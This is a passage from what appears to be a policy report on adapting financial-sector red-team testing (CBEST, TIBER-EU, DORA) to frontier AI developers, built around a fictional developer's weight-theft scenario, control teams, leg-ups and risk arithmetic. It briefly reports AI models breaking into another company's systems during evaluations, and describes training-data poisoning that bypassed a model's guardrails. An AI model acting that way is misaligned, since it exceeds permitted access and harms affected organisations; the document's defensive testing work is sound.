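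CBEST's original aim was also broader than the rule suggests. In his launch speech, as quoted by Private Banker International, Gracie described testing against the attacks with the most potential to harm financial stability, "combining probability and impact". On that reading, a test should include an improbable attack if the harm would be great enough. An attack that would cause the permanent loss of a frontier model's weights is a strong candidate.

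TIBER-EU's scenario X is a way around the rule, but only for one scenario per test. If a top-tier state attacker could appear only in that scenario, an AI developer could devote most of its test to simulating criminals.

A better rule for AI developers would require evidence for each method in a scenario but not for the combination. The provider would have to show that some attacker had used each method against some organisation, though not necessarily an AI company. RAND found real-world use of the vast majority of the 38 methods in its study, so this standard would still leave a wide choice. It would exclude purely invented methods without requiring a model to have been stolen already.

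### What is known about states and AI developers

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about related activities and is easy to overinterpret.

Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, reported that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to stealing data. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The finding covers the attackers' methods but not their targets. Even so, a scenario about a state attacker should now give the attacker AI agents.

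There is also evidence that rivals want the capabilities of frontier models. Meserole warned of industrial-scale "adversarial distillation", in which a company breaches a provider's terms by training its own model on the answers of the provider's stronger one. The new model picks up many of the original's abilities but none of its safeguards.

Distillation is different from weight theft, although RAND includes it in its list of methods. A distiller can use the public service like any other customer, without breaking into anything, and ends up with an imitation of the model, whereas a thief gets the model itself. Developers defend against distillation by watching for suspicious customers and against theft by controlling access to files. Large-scale distillation is therefore decent evidence of motive but weak evidence that the same people could or would break in. It might even reduce the motive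 to steal a released model, but not an unreleased one, which outsiders cannot query and so cannot distil.

At least one case of tampering has occurred outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* describes how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. One person did this alone, which suggests that a state could too, but it is not evidence that any state has.

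### RAND's five categories of attacker

Because few incidents are known, a provider could start from what attackers can do. RAND's 2024 study defines five categories of attacker capability by the effort behind a single operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five in their work on training methods.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with some professional knowledge | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
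| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools and servers |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but existing access |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
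| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The categories describe operations, so the same state can appear in both the fourth and the fifth. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 fourth-category operations a year, but the fifth category covers only the few operations they care about most. A frontier developer should therefore expect to face the fourth category. Whether it also faces the fifth, which covers top-tier state attacks, depends on how much a government wants its models.

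The budgets can be misleading because a state that has already built its tools and networks can reuse them. Another operation then costs it far less than the same attack would cost a newcomer.

RAND's experts largely agreed about what the first three categories of attacker could do, but disagreed much more about the last two. Some of the widest differences concerned side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a machine's electrical emissions, and large stocks of unknown software flaws. RAND judges that eight of its 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for the first three categories but feasible for states. A scenario built around one of those eight rests more on expert judgement than on evidence, and the intelligence report should make that clear.

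### What a scenario can represent and what it must assume

A red team can imitate some of a top-tier state's methods. For the rest, the scenario has to start by assuming that the attacker has already used them successfully. The existing schemes do not specify which methods belong in which group for AI developers, so what follows is inference.

**Unknown software flaws.** A skilled red team may find a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and AI is making this easier. According to Meserole, frontier agents can now identify new vulnerabilities on their own. But a state may hold a large stock of such flaws and pick whichever one fits. A test can't reproduce that stock, but the control team can give the red team the access that one flaw would provide, such as control of a single machine. CBEST already allows something similar when the red team simulates a weakness that the bank has fixed.

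**Recruited staff.** The scenario should assume that the recruitment worked and test what the recruit could then do. Testers cannot ethically find out whether a real engineer would take a large bribe or give in to threats against relatives. They also have too little time to get someone hired and promoted, although RAND lists planting job candidates as an attack method. An employee who knows about the test can lend the red team an account and explain how their own team works.

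**Physical access.** Testers can try to talk their way into an office if the developer agrees. The ECB includes ways into the premises in the intelligence report where relevant, while the Bank of England gives physical attacks as an example of what may fall outside a CBEST test. RAND's list extends to armed break-ins and military takeovers, which a developer can only discuss in a tabletop exercise.

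**Tampered hardware.** A red team can plant small devices. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Testers can't alter chips at the factory or intercept a shipment of servers, so the scenario can instead treat one server as compromised from the day it arrived and test whether the machines around it trust it too much.

A test that starts from an assumption shows how far an attacker could get from that point, but not how likely anyone is to reach it. The plan should therefore label each step as assumed or tested. Otherwise a board might conclude that its hiring checks had failed, when nobody had tested them.

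### Using classified intelligence

Intelligence agencies know things about state attackers that commercial providers don't, and CBEST originally drew on that knowledge. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016), GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, reviewed the threat intelligence where required before the red team received it. The red team could draft its plan during the review.

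The 2024 edition does not list this review as a step. The regulator now checks whether the bank has signed up for the Early Warning Service of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The service alerts organisations to threats against their own networks and draws on some feeds not available elsewhere. The alerts help a bank defend itself, but they are a poor substitute for an expert review of the scenarios.

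Several proposals would have AI developers and government share more intelligence. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, list intelligence-sharing as one way government and industry could cooperate even without binding security rules. *AI Integrity* recommends a centre, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, where developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence.

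The Frontier Model Forum's six members already share information about threats and vulnerabilities under a voluntary agreement, and many frontier developers also have voluntary channels to the US government. Meserole argues for strengthening these arrangements before building new ones. Companies also need clearer guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they give an agency could become public.

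One way an agency could help with a test is by writing a declassified summary. For example, it could say that a certain country has tried to recruit staff at AI companies, without revealing how it knows. The grading system in STAR-FS suits this because it lets people weigh intelligence whose original source they don't know. But a summary safe enough to release may be too vague to shape a scenario, and neither the developer nor the provider could check it.

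The other way is to copy the old GCHQ review. The provider would write its scenarios from public evidence, and cleared officials would then tell it which were unrealistic or what was missing. The agency would give away less, since it could object to a step without explaining why. This approach looks like the better choice for a first round of tests, but it depends on the agency being frank, and an agency that uses a method itself may prefer not to draw attention to it.

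### A scenario for Larkfield

A scenario for Larkfield, the fictional developer, might begin with a leading state that has enough computing power to run a frontier model but is behind in developing its own. The state's intelligence service wants Larkfield's unreleased model. The operation falls into RAND's fifth category.

Two years ago, the service recruited a researcher in Larkfield's London office who can run jobs on the weights but should not be able to copy them. The service wants the theft to stay secret, so it prefers a slow, quiet route to a fast one. The target is the two-terabyte dummy file.

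| Step | Status | Basis | Key system | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start with a researcher's account and laptop | Assumed | RAND lists bribery and extortion among its methods | Researcher's account | None, because the control team provides both |
| 2. Find out where copies of the weights are kept | Tested | Provider's judgement that a recruit would look for this first | Internal documents and chat | The red team names the location of the dummy file |
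| 3. Gain the right to read the file and use its key | Tested | RAND lists the expansion of illegitimate access | Research cluster and weight store | The red team reads the code phrase inside Larkfield's network |
| 4. Move the file out of the company | Tested | The attacker's goal | Connections from the cluster to the internet | The red team reads the code phrase on its own server |

A second scenario could begin with a tampered server at one of Larkfield's cloud hosts. If the attack also passed through the research cluster, it could share the first scenario's fourth step, which the red team would carry out once and record under both scenarios.

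The validation workshop would have to address the difference in speed between the red team and a real attacker. A patient service could spread the theft of two terabytes over a year, taking about 5.5 gigabytes a day. Even if it started on the first morning, a red team with 12 weeks would have to move about 24 gigabytes a day, so it would be easier to notice. If Larkfield's blue team caught the transfer, the authority should ask Larkfield to show whether the alarm would also have gone off at the lower rate.

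## The control team, secrecy and safety on live systems

Once the attack plan is final, the red team attacks the organisation's live systems, while the defenders believe the intruders are real. The control team has to keep the test secret and stop it from doing damage, and these jobs often conflict.

### Who sits on the control team

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) calls for the smallest team that has the skills, knowledge of the bank and authority to manage a test. The bank's board delegates the work to a control team lead, who needs direct access to senior management and a deputy who can step in at any time. The lead picks a few experts on the systems in scope and perhaps a project manager. The team usually also includes a top executive, such as the chief operating officer, who does little of the daily work but can make a difficult decision in confidence. A supplier that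 runs part of a critical function may also have a representative on the team.

The Bank of England usually allows one expert for each system on the control team. It wants the team's senior members to come from the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents. If an analyst notices the red team and reports it, the report then reaches someone who knows about the test before anyone calls the police. The control team must work separately from the blue team but still hear what it finds, so at least one member needs a job that normally includes receiving those findings.

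The bank chooses the control team's members, but the authority can veto them. In CBEST, the team's co-ordinator needs the regulator's approval to add or remove anyone. Under the EU rules, the authority must validate the original team and every later change. This makes it harder for a bank to tell the head of its monitoring centre about the test midway through if the attack is going badly for the bank.

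The ECB's estimates of weekly hours add up to roughly 410 to 950 hours for the control team lead over a test of about 60 weeks, and 250 to 530 for each other member. The work is heaviest during the attack, when the lead may spend 30 hours a week on the test. A bank with nobody suitable can hire an outside lead who doesn't also work for the threat intelligence provider or the red team.

### Keeping the test secret

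Everyone refers to the test by a code name. Rob Wassink, who manages tests at the Dutch central bank, gave "Golden Goat" and "Crazy Canary" as examples in an interview with the Verbond van Verzekeraars, the Dutch insurers' association. The European Commission limits even the few people who know of the test to the information each of them needs.

Control team members should sign confidentiality agreements. The ECB presents these partly as protection for the members, who have to do their normal jobs for months without raising suspicion. A lawyer or procurement officer who helps only briefly may have to sign one too.

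Under CBEST, the control team also removes personal information and technical details, such as server names and network addresses, from reports before sending them to the regulator. Nobody else at the bank may see the final intelligence reports until the whole process is over.

The providers also wait until the attack has finished to review the bank's threat intelligence and its detection and response, because if they questioned security staff earlier, the staff would wonder why.

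The test is kept secret mainly to get a true measure of detection and response. A red team can show that a password is weak even if the defenders know about the test, but only an unannounced attack can show whether an analyst follows up a strange login at 3 a.m. or how long an intruder can go unnoticed. If the defenders find out, the findings about detection lose most of their value. Those about access controls may still hold, unless the defenders tightened the controls in response.

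### When secrecy fails

In CBEST, the control team must tell the regulator immediately if it suspects a leak. The Bank of England counts warning the security team about the test as manipulation of the test. Under TIBER-EU, the authority's test manager can invalidate a test whose secrecy is compromised. The bank may continue the test for its own benefit, but it gets no attestation. The ECB can also end a test that breaks the rules at one of the large banks it supervises and require the bank to repeat it.

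Detection by the blue team is different, because catching intruders is its job. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) suggests a cover story, such as a local penetration test, to explain what the blue team has seen. Alternatively, the control team can pause the attack until the blue team is less alert. The red team then needs new methods, since resuming with those already detected is a common mistake. Under the Commission's rules, the control team proposes how to continue the test in secret, and the test managers have to approve. They can agree to tell the person who spotted the attack about the test if that keeps it secret from everyone else.

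If the test can no longer be kept secret, the red and blue teams can continue part of it openly, as a last resort and with the authority's approval. In one version, "catch-and-release", the blue team reports each suspicious sign to the red team, which confirms whether it was responsible. If it was, the blue team unblocks the account or machine so the attack can continue. Time spent testing openly counts towards the 12-week minimum, and scenarios that the blue team hasn't discovered can remain secret.

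The test is hardest to manage when the blue team starts to escalate. The bank wants to see how its staff handle an emergency, so the ECB tells the control team to step in only if the response would harm the business or bring in outsiders, for example by shutting down critical servers, filing a police report or notifying the supervisor. The control team should then pause the test and deal with the problem while revealing as little as possible. If the police, intelligence services or other banks are already involved and the team can't stop the escalation, it should halt the test at once and reveal at least part of it. Otherwise those bodies would waste effort on a fictional attack, and later tests might suffer.

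A real attack may also happen during the test. The blue team then needs to tell the real attackers from the testers, so the control team may have to reveal the test or postpone it.

### Live systems and the power to halt

Like DORA, CBEST requires testing on live production systems, unless there are legal or ethical constraints. The Commission acknowledges that a test could crash a system, interrupt a service, or lose, alter or expose data.

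The control team therefore assesses the risks beforehand and reviews them throughout the test. Under the EU rules, it must consider harm to the bank, to other firms and to financial stability. The Commission lists damage by the blue team as a separate risk from damage by the red team. This is sensible, because a defender who unplugs a payment server to stop a simulated attack causes a real outage. The assessment must also cover the chance that the bank won't fully restore its systems afterwards. The ECB tells banks to check before the test that they have working backups.

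Testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical function, make uncontrolled changes to data or destroy equipment without authorisation. In CBEST, the red team may go no further than a position from which it could launch a destructive attack. The EU rules also call for kill switches tied to the scope and dates of the test. At the end, the testers must remove their backdoors and securely delete the passwords they collected.

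The rules differ on who can halt an attack. In CBEST, the control team can order a temporary halt at any time if it fears damage. The Commission's rules let the control team lead suspend a test in exceptional circumstances. Under the ECB's guide for significant banks, the control team may pause a test "in agreement with the TM" (the test manager). Since the Commission's rules take precedence and don't require the test manager's agreement, a lead who sees a payment system failing should stop the attack first and call the test manager afterwards.

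There appears to be no published case of a CBEST, TIBER-EU or DORA test harming a bank or its customers. This is only modestly reassuring, because the tests are confidential and a bank that suffered a brief outage would have little reason to explain the cause. Other kinds of test have gone wrong. International Business Times UK's *A loud noise shut down ING Bank's main data center in Romania* describes a drill in which the noise of inert gas being released damaged dozens of hard drives. The centre was offline for about 10 hours, and customers couldn't withdraw cash. The closest case among AI developers is the internal evaluations in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

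### A control team at an AI developer

No existing scheme says who should manage a secret test at a frontier developer, so this part is inference. Larkfield, the fictional developer, might appoint five people:

- its head of risk, as lead;
- its chief security officer, who would hear about any serious incident;
- an engineer who knows the weight store;
- a senior member of the training team, who can judge whether a step would endanger a training run;
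- a contact at Host A, the cloud company that houses the training cluster.

The third appointment is harder to fill. Suppose only three of Larkfield's 40 security staff really understand the weight store, and those three also defend it. If one of them joins the control team, the blue team loses one of its three experts on the most important target, and the test may make Larkfield look weaker than it is. If none of them joins, the control team may approve a step without understanding what it could break. Larkfield could choose someone who helped build the store but has since moved to another job.

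Colleagues would also notice if an engineer spent up to two days a week for three months on something they couldn't discuss. An outside lead could take over some of the work. The control team should keep its documents off Larkfield's ordinary systems, partly because the company's AI agents can read so much of what is stored there. An engineer might ask an agent an innocent question about the weight store and get an answer that quotes the test plan.

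Larkfield could probably keep a test's date and scenarios secret, but staff would know about any legal duty to undergo tests and could guess when the next one was due. The authority could make guessing harder by varying the interval between tests. Regular private red teaming would also help by providing a believable cover story, but it might teach staff to dismiss real intruders as testers.

After the attack, the authority could ask each defender when they first suspected a test and compare the answers with the security logs. It could then give less weight to anything detected after the first suspicion. This seems more realistic than treating secrecy as either intact or lost, as long as the defenders have no reason to hide what they knew.

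Escalation would also be harder to contain than at a bank. A developer that thinks a foreign state is copying its best model might call the FBI, its cloud hosts and rival developers within an hour. The test authority should therefore make sure beforehand that one trusted official at the relevant agency knows the test's code name, so that a call the control team fails to stop doesn't set off a national response.

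### What is safe during a training run

Suppose Larkfield is training a model on 20,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. If the red team crashes the cluster, or the blue team disconnects it, each idle day costs about $960,000, but Larkfield can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Unnoticed corruption is worse, because if the red team accidentally damages the training data and nobody finds out for three weeks, Larkfield may have to discard about $20 million of computing.

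In *AI Integrity*, Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne similarly warn that an attack on a real training run could irreversibly corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars' worth of computing. They propose that specialists attack isolated clusters, replica training pipelines and representative checkpoints instead. Their argument covers only attempts to sabotage or subvert a model through training, not break-ins to the infrastructure.

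Even with replicas, they are unsure how to test the poisoning of data used in the first and longest stage of training. Later training may remove the poisoned behaviour, so a test that ended before then would prove little. If the poison survived in a real model and was hard to remove, the developer might have to restart training from the beginning.

One proposal is to give the attackers every advantage in the first rounds, including full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then remove these advantages step by step. Testers would learn how strong the defences must be before the blue team can detect and block an attack. This would be very difficult on a live run, where each successful round could leave the model damaged.

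Banerjee and Aarne concede that replicas are less realistic and aren't confident that they are realistic enough. The lost realism probably matters most in tests of whether someone could steal the weights. Engineers would build a replica from the pipeline as they understand it, so it would leave out the forgotten accounts and muted alarms that a thief relies on. Whether poisoned data changes a model's behaviour depends more on the data and the training method, which engineers can copy fairly well. But a replica small enough to be affordable might react differently from the full-sized model.

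For Larkfield, this suggests testing theft on live systems and tampering mostly on replicas. The division below is an inference and not part of any existing scheme.

| Red team's step | Where to test it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Search chat and documents for the location of the weights | Live systems | Testers see confidential material |
| Get into the weight store and read the dummy file | Live systems | A changed permission locks out a real job |
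| Move the dummy file out of the company | Live systems, with a speed limit | The transfer slows traffic that the training run needs |
| Take over a machine in the training cluster | A live machine that is not part of the current run | The attack spreads to machines that are |
| Add a marker record to an unused data folder | Live systems | Someone later trains a model on that folder |
| Alter training data, training code or a checkpoint | Replica | The run produces a corrupted model |

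The blue team may endanger the run more than the red team, whose steps the control team has approved in advance. Disconnecting the cluster could be the right response to a real theft, so the test should show whether the blue team would do it. The control team could let the blue team decide to disconnect it, record how long the decision took, and intervene just before the blue team acts. This would work only if the chief security officer had to approve the disconnection and could delay it without explaining why.

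Larkfield's control team should also be able to halt the red team without asking anyone. The authority could require a written reason within a day and decide when the attack resumes, to prevent the control team from using that power to avoid an embarrassing result.

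## Running the attack and giving leg-ups

The EU rules require an attack to last at least 12 weeks. Its length must be in proportion to the scope of the test, the size of the firm and the number of suppliers involved, so some attacks will last longer, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) notes. The control team, the test managers and both providers must agree on when the attack ends, so a bank can't end it on its own when the testers get close to succeeding.

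### In, through and out

Under the EU rules, the plan must allow time in every scenario for three stages, called "in", "through" and "out". To get in, the red team studies the target, prepares its tools and gains a first foothold, perhaps by tricking an employee or planting a small device in an office. It then moves through the network towards the systems in scope, reusing any password or permission it picks up. In the "out" stage, it carries out the simulated attacker's goal, such as reading the agreed data, and withdraws.

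The last stage of the attack may be the slowest at an AI developer, because a thief has to get terabytes of data out of the company. It can be brief at a bank, where the testers may only need to show that they could redirect a payment. CBEST's minimum criteria already cover this stage, since the Bank of England wants scenarios to test where data leaves a network as well as where it enters.

The testers report to the control team and the test managers at least once a week, and the ECB strongly recommends daily meetings as well. In CBEST, they say which flags they have reached, which they haven't, and when they might need help. Before the attack, they give the control team a list of the web domains, email addresses and files they expect to use. If the blue team later finds a domain, address or file that isn't on the list, it may belong to a real attacker.

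The red team can improvise with methods that aren't in the plan, but it needs approval to change its targets, the scope or the timeline. The ECB says the scenarios are not a playbook to follow exactly, and a team that meets an obstacle should look for another way round, as a real attacker would.

Some changes to the test plan come from the bank's own calendar. The ECB mentions periods when a bank freezes changes to its systems or is working on its quarterly accounts. The launch of a new model could cause similar delays at an AI developer. If the red team runs out of time before finishing the scenarios, the Bank of England wants the parties to consider extending the test.

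### The rules for leg-ups

The European Commission allows leg-ups only where the testers can't advance on their own and no reasonable alternative exists. Lack of time or resources is an acceptable reason. The help can be information, such as a description of how a payment system works, or access, such as a login or a connection to an internal network.

According to the ECB, a red team might get stuck because it has run out of time, it doesn't know enough about the business, or the firm has defended itself successfully. Only the last is clearly good news for the firm, so the report should explain why each leg-up was necessary.

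Before the attack begins, the parties set out in the plan what each possible leg-up consists of, who will provide it, by what deadline, and what procedure they will follow. The control team then prepares, for example by setting up an account that it can hand over without alerting the blue team. If the red team hasn't reached a milestone by its deadline, the control team provides the leg-up where necessary.

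Under the EU rules, the control team and the test authority approve planned leg-ups as part of the attack plan. The control team and the test managers must also approve any leg-up added or changed during the attack. The ECB's stricter framework calls for both to approve every leg-up. In its guide for significant banks, the ECB makes the control team responsible for leg-ups and the bank's management body accountable for them. CBEST requires the regulator's agreement.

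Deadlines for leg-ups matter because the control team has a reason to delay. Each leg-up takes the red team closer to systems where it might find something embarrassing, and help that arrives in the last week comes too late to use. The Commission requires the control team to provide leg-ups in good time. A fixed deadline makes this easier to enforce, because the test manager can see when the team has missed it.

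A leg-up can also be too generous. The ECB lets the control team decide what form the help takes, but the framework limits the inside information that a firm gives its intelligence provider to what an advanced attacker with more time and fewer scruples could have obtained. It would make sense to apply the same limit to leg-ups at AI developers. For example, a red team that can't reach the weights might receive one engineer's access rights, but not control of the whole cluster.

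The red team's report must list every leg-up, the flags the team reached and missed, and the attack paths that worked and failed. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also calls for leg-ups to be mentioned in the plain-language summary for the board. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), they also appear in the summary that the firm sends to the authority. But the European Commission doesn't require the attestation to mention them, so someone who reads only the attestation can't tell how much help the red team had.

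### How one test can answer two questions

Without leg-ups, an attack would end at the first defence the red team couldn't get past. The firm would learn that this defence had held, but nothing about the ones behind it. With a leg-up, the test can also show what would have happened if that defence had failed.

In the spy scenario at Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, the red team starts with a recruited researcher's account and tries to steal the two-terabyte dummy file. The plan allows two weeks to find the file, five to gain access to it and its key, and five to move it out of the company.

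The red team finds the dummy file's location in an internal document in week 2. It then spends five weeks trying to gain access, but a reviewer refuses its requests for extra permissions and it can't get the decryption key. At the end of week 7, the control team provides the planned leg-up, which lets the researcher's account read and decrypt the file. The testers never get permission to read the real weights, which the leg-up doesn't cover.

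The red team spends the last five weeks copying the file to its own server, at about 57 gigabytes a day, without anyone at Larkfield noticing. The controls on access held for five weeks against this team, but the controls on outgoing data failed. If the test had ended in week 7, Larkfield's board would have learned only that the access controls held.

The missed transfer is a particularly clear finding because a spy with a year to spare could copy the file about ten times more slowly, which would be even harder to notice.

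### Multiplying the chances

For the theft to succeed, the attacker has to complete every step. The chance of success is therefore the chance of completing the first step, multiplied by the chance of completing each later step given that the earlier ones succeeded:

P(theft) = P(recruit) × P(find) × P(access) × P(remove)

Suppose the true chances for this state's intelligence service are 50% for recruiting a researcher, 90% for finding the weights, 20% for gaining access and 80% for getting the weights out unnoticed. The chance of theft by this route is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 7%. If Larkfield monitored its outgoing data well enough to cut the last figure to 10%, the chance of theft would fall to about 1%. A test that stopped at the access controls couldn't show this difference.

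Nobody at Larkfield knows the true chances, and the test provides a different kind of evidence about each one.

| Step | True chance (invented) | Result of the test | What Larkfield learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit a researcher | 50% | Assumed | Nothing | Whether its vetting and support for staff would prevent it |
| Find the weights | 90% | Succeeded without help | An ordinary researcher's account is enough | How often other attackers would succeed |
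| Gain access and use the key | 20% | Failed in five weeks; leg-up given | The controls stopped this team's attempts | Whether a better or more patient team would get through |
| Move the weights out | 80% | Succeeded after the leg-up | Someone with access can remove the file unnoticed | Whether an attacker who broke in would have been noticed earlier |

The available published estimates can't fill the gaps because they don't fit the calculation. With experts' help, RAND scored the feasibility of 38 attack methods from 1 to 5. Each score covers a single method used against an average technology company with basic security. A method counts as successful even if it only helps an attacker get closer to the weights, so multiplying the scores would not give the chance of a complete theft.

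The 7% also covers only one route and one attempt. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real attackers typically combine several methods, in sequence or in parallel. Attackers can also try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one would succeed slightly more than half the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a control that stops the first attempt may stop the others too.

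### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying the figures works only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. A leg-up makes this difficult because the red team reaches the next step differently from a real attacker.

Larkfield's testers received access to the weight store without having to break in. A spy who broke in might have set off an alarm and put the blue team on watch before the file began to move, so the test could make the theft look easier than it is. But an attacker who can defeat the access controls is probably more skilled than a team that couldn't, and so may also be better at hiding the transfer.

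A developer can also underestimate its risk if it treats its defences as separate layers when one weakness affects several steps of an attack. Suppose Larkfield's monitoring of researchers' accounts is equally likely to be good or poor. If it is poor, an attacker has an 80% chance of getting past each of the last two steps, and if it is good, only 10%. The average for each step is 45%, and multiplying the two averages gives about 20%. But the true chance of getting past both is 32.5%, because poor monitoring would help the attacker at both steps.

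The red team should look for such common causes when it writes its report. For example, if the same overworked group reviews access requests and investigates unusual transfers, many false alarms could weaken both defences.

### One attempt is a very small sample

Larkfield's red team made one sustained attempt to gain access, and it failed. A team with a 95% chance of success would still fail one time in 20, so a single failure can't rule out a chance that high by the usual statistical standard.

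More tests would lower that upper limit only slowly. Ten failures in a row would bring it down to about 26%, and getting it below 5% would take 59. At one test every three years, Larkfield would need about 175 years, and its systems would have changed completely by then.

This calculation treats each attempt as a coin toss and ignores everything the testers learned, so it undervalues the test. If the red team's logs show that it tried six ways to get the key and that a separate, well-designed control blocked each one, that is much better evidence than knowing only that the team failed. If the team spent four of its five weeks waiting for a reply to a permission request, its failure is weak evidence about the controls. Larkfield's board should therefore ask what the testers tried and why it didn't work, as well as whether they reached the flag.

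### The difference in effort

The EU rules require a red team to have at least three members: a manager with five years' experience and two testers with at least two years each. If all three worked full-time for the minimum 12 weeks, they would put in 36 person-weeks. The table compares this with RAND's categories of attacker, taking RAND's "several months" to mean three months and "years" to mean two years.

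| Operation | People | Time | Person-weeks | Compared with the smallest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest test under the EU rules | 3 | 12 weeks | 36 | 1 |
| A larger test (invented) | 8 | 20 weeks | 160 | About 4 times |
| Crime syndicate | 10 | 3 months | 130 | About 4 times |
| Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 | 1 year | 5,200 | About 140 times |
| Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | 2 years | 104,000 | About 2,900 times |

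These ratios are rough because RAND's figures describe the upper end of each category, and not everyone in a state operation would be attacking the same company at once. Threat intelligence, inside information and leg-ups also save the red team a lot of work. AI agents let a small team do more, although states can use them too.

Even so, the smallest permitted test involves less work than a serious criminal operation, and no realistic extension would bring it close to a top-tier state attack. Doubling the attack to 24 weeks would cut the last ratio from about 2,900 to about 1,400. Government red teams that run much longer campaigns could narrow the difference further.

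More time also wouldn't give a commercial red team everything a state has. RAND describes many cases in which states developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them, and a red team can't try a method it doesn't know about.

### What success and failure show

A top-tier state can do almost anything a commercial red team can, so if the red team succeeds, a state probably could too. The red team's failure is much weaker evidence that a state would fail, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

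Suppose the test authority initially puts the chance that a top-tier state could steal Larkfield's weights at 50%. It estimates that a red team would reach the flag without help in 30% of tests if a state could steal the weights, and in 2% if a state could not, perhaps because someone had protected the dummy file badly. A successful attack would raise the authority's estimate to about 94%, while a failed one would lower it only to about 42%.

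A red team's success still needs careful interpretation. The team may take risks that a secretive intelligence service would avoid, because the testers have little to lose if they are caught. And if the team needed a leg-up, its success is strong evidence only about the steps that followed. Larkfield's test shows that someone with access to the weights could remove them, but leaves open whether an outsider could get that access.

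The ECB asks testers to state how sophisticated an attacker needed to be. In its example, the scenario simulates an attack by a state, but an intermediate hacker with existing tools could have carried it out. Such a finding would be especially useful to an AI developer, because it would mean that fixing the problem was urgent even if no state was interested in the company.

### Can leg-ups and expert opinion make up the difference?

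Defenders of the bank schemes can reply that nobody expects 12 weeks of testing to match years of spying. A leg-up makes up for the time or the illegal methods that the red team lacks. At the end of a CBEST test, the testers also tell the regulator and the bank what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. The ECB lets testers describe how much further a real attacker could have gone, and requires them to estimate the possible impact.

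This answers much of the objection. Larkfield doesn't know how long its access controls would hold against a state, but it knows not to rely on them alone, because nothing behind them stopped the theft. It can improve its monitoring of outgoing data without first finding out how strong the access controls are.

But a leg-up takes the red team past a defence without measuring its strength. It also helps only on the paths the testers chose, so a route that nobody considered remains untested. The testers' opinion can fill some of this gap. They might reasonably say that another month would have been enough to find a flaw in Larkfield's key management software. They are much less able to judge what a state could do with methods they have never seen, and they may be reluctant to criticise a client that could hire them again.

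A test authority for AI developers could make these opinions more useful by asking for them earlier. Before each leg-up, the testers would write down how many more people and weeks they thought they needed, what kind of flaw or help would get them through, and how confident they were. Their estimate then couldn't be influenced by what they found in the later stages. The authority could also put the same questions to a second team that had read the logs but had no commercial relationship with the developer. If the two teams gave very different answers, Larkfield would know that its apparent success at that step was based on a guess.

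## Who carries out the attack

The quality of a red team's findings depends on its skill and its freedom to report bad news. The team also finishes the test knowing how to break into the organisation. Financial regulators have rules for all of this, but they wrote them for a market with many banks and many testing firms.

### How testers qualify

To work on a CBEST test, a company must pass an accreditation process run by the Bank of England and belong to CREST, the industry body, which enforces a code of conduct. Some of its staff also need individual certificates. CREST offers separate ones for managers of threat intelligence work, managers of simulated attacks and the specialists who carry out the attacks. The attack manager must show competence in managing risks to live systems as well as in penetration testing. Certificate holders sign off all the major activities and documents. A bank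 that suspects a provider is using underqualified staff must tell the regulator.

The EU relies more on experience. Article 27 of DORA requires testers of the highest suitability and reputation, who either hold certification from an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct. The European Commission also requires outside testers to supply at least five references, and their team members to have taken part in at least five earlier assignments between them. For the threat intelligence provider, the minimum is three of each. Both need insurance that covers their own misconduct and negligence. Before the bank signs a contract, it has to show the test managers evidence that the providers meet these requirements, and it can't go ahead if the authority thinks a provider doesn't meet them.

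A bank that can't find a provider who meets all the criteria may, as an exception, hire a less qualified one if it takes steps to reduce the added risk and records them. With AI developers, this exception could easily become the norm, because few testers are likely to have attacked a training cluster. CREST developed its attack certificates with financial regulators, so a certificate wouldn't by itself show that the holder understands how a developer stores and serves a model. A test authority could instead ask candidates to attack a replica of a weight store. No scheme includes this suggestion, but it would give new testers some experience without giving them access to a real model.

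### Permission to attack

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, including the UK under the Computer Misuse Act, and being hired to test security is not a defence if the client had no right to give permission. A CBEST test can't move past the procurement stage until the bank has confirmed to the regulator that the right contracts are in place. The red team must make sure it has permission to test the systems in scope.

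Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, has offices in California and London and rents servers in Ireland, so its lawyers would have to check at least three sets of laws. Larkfield could authorise attacks only on what it controls, which excludes an engineer's home router and private email account. A foreign spy might well start with those, so the red team would have to assume that this step had already succeeded.

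### Internal testers and rotation

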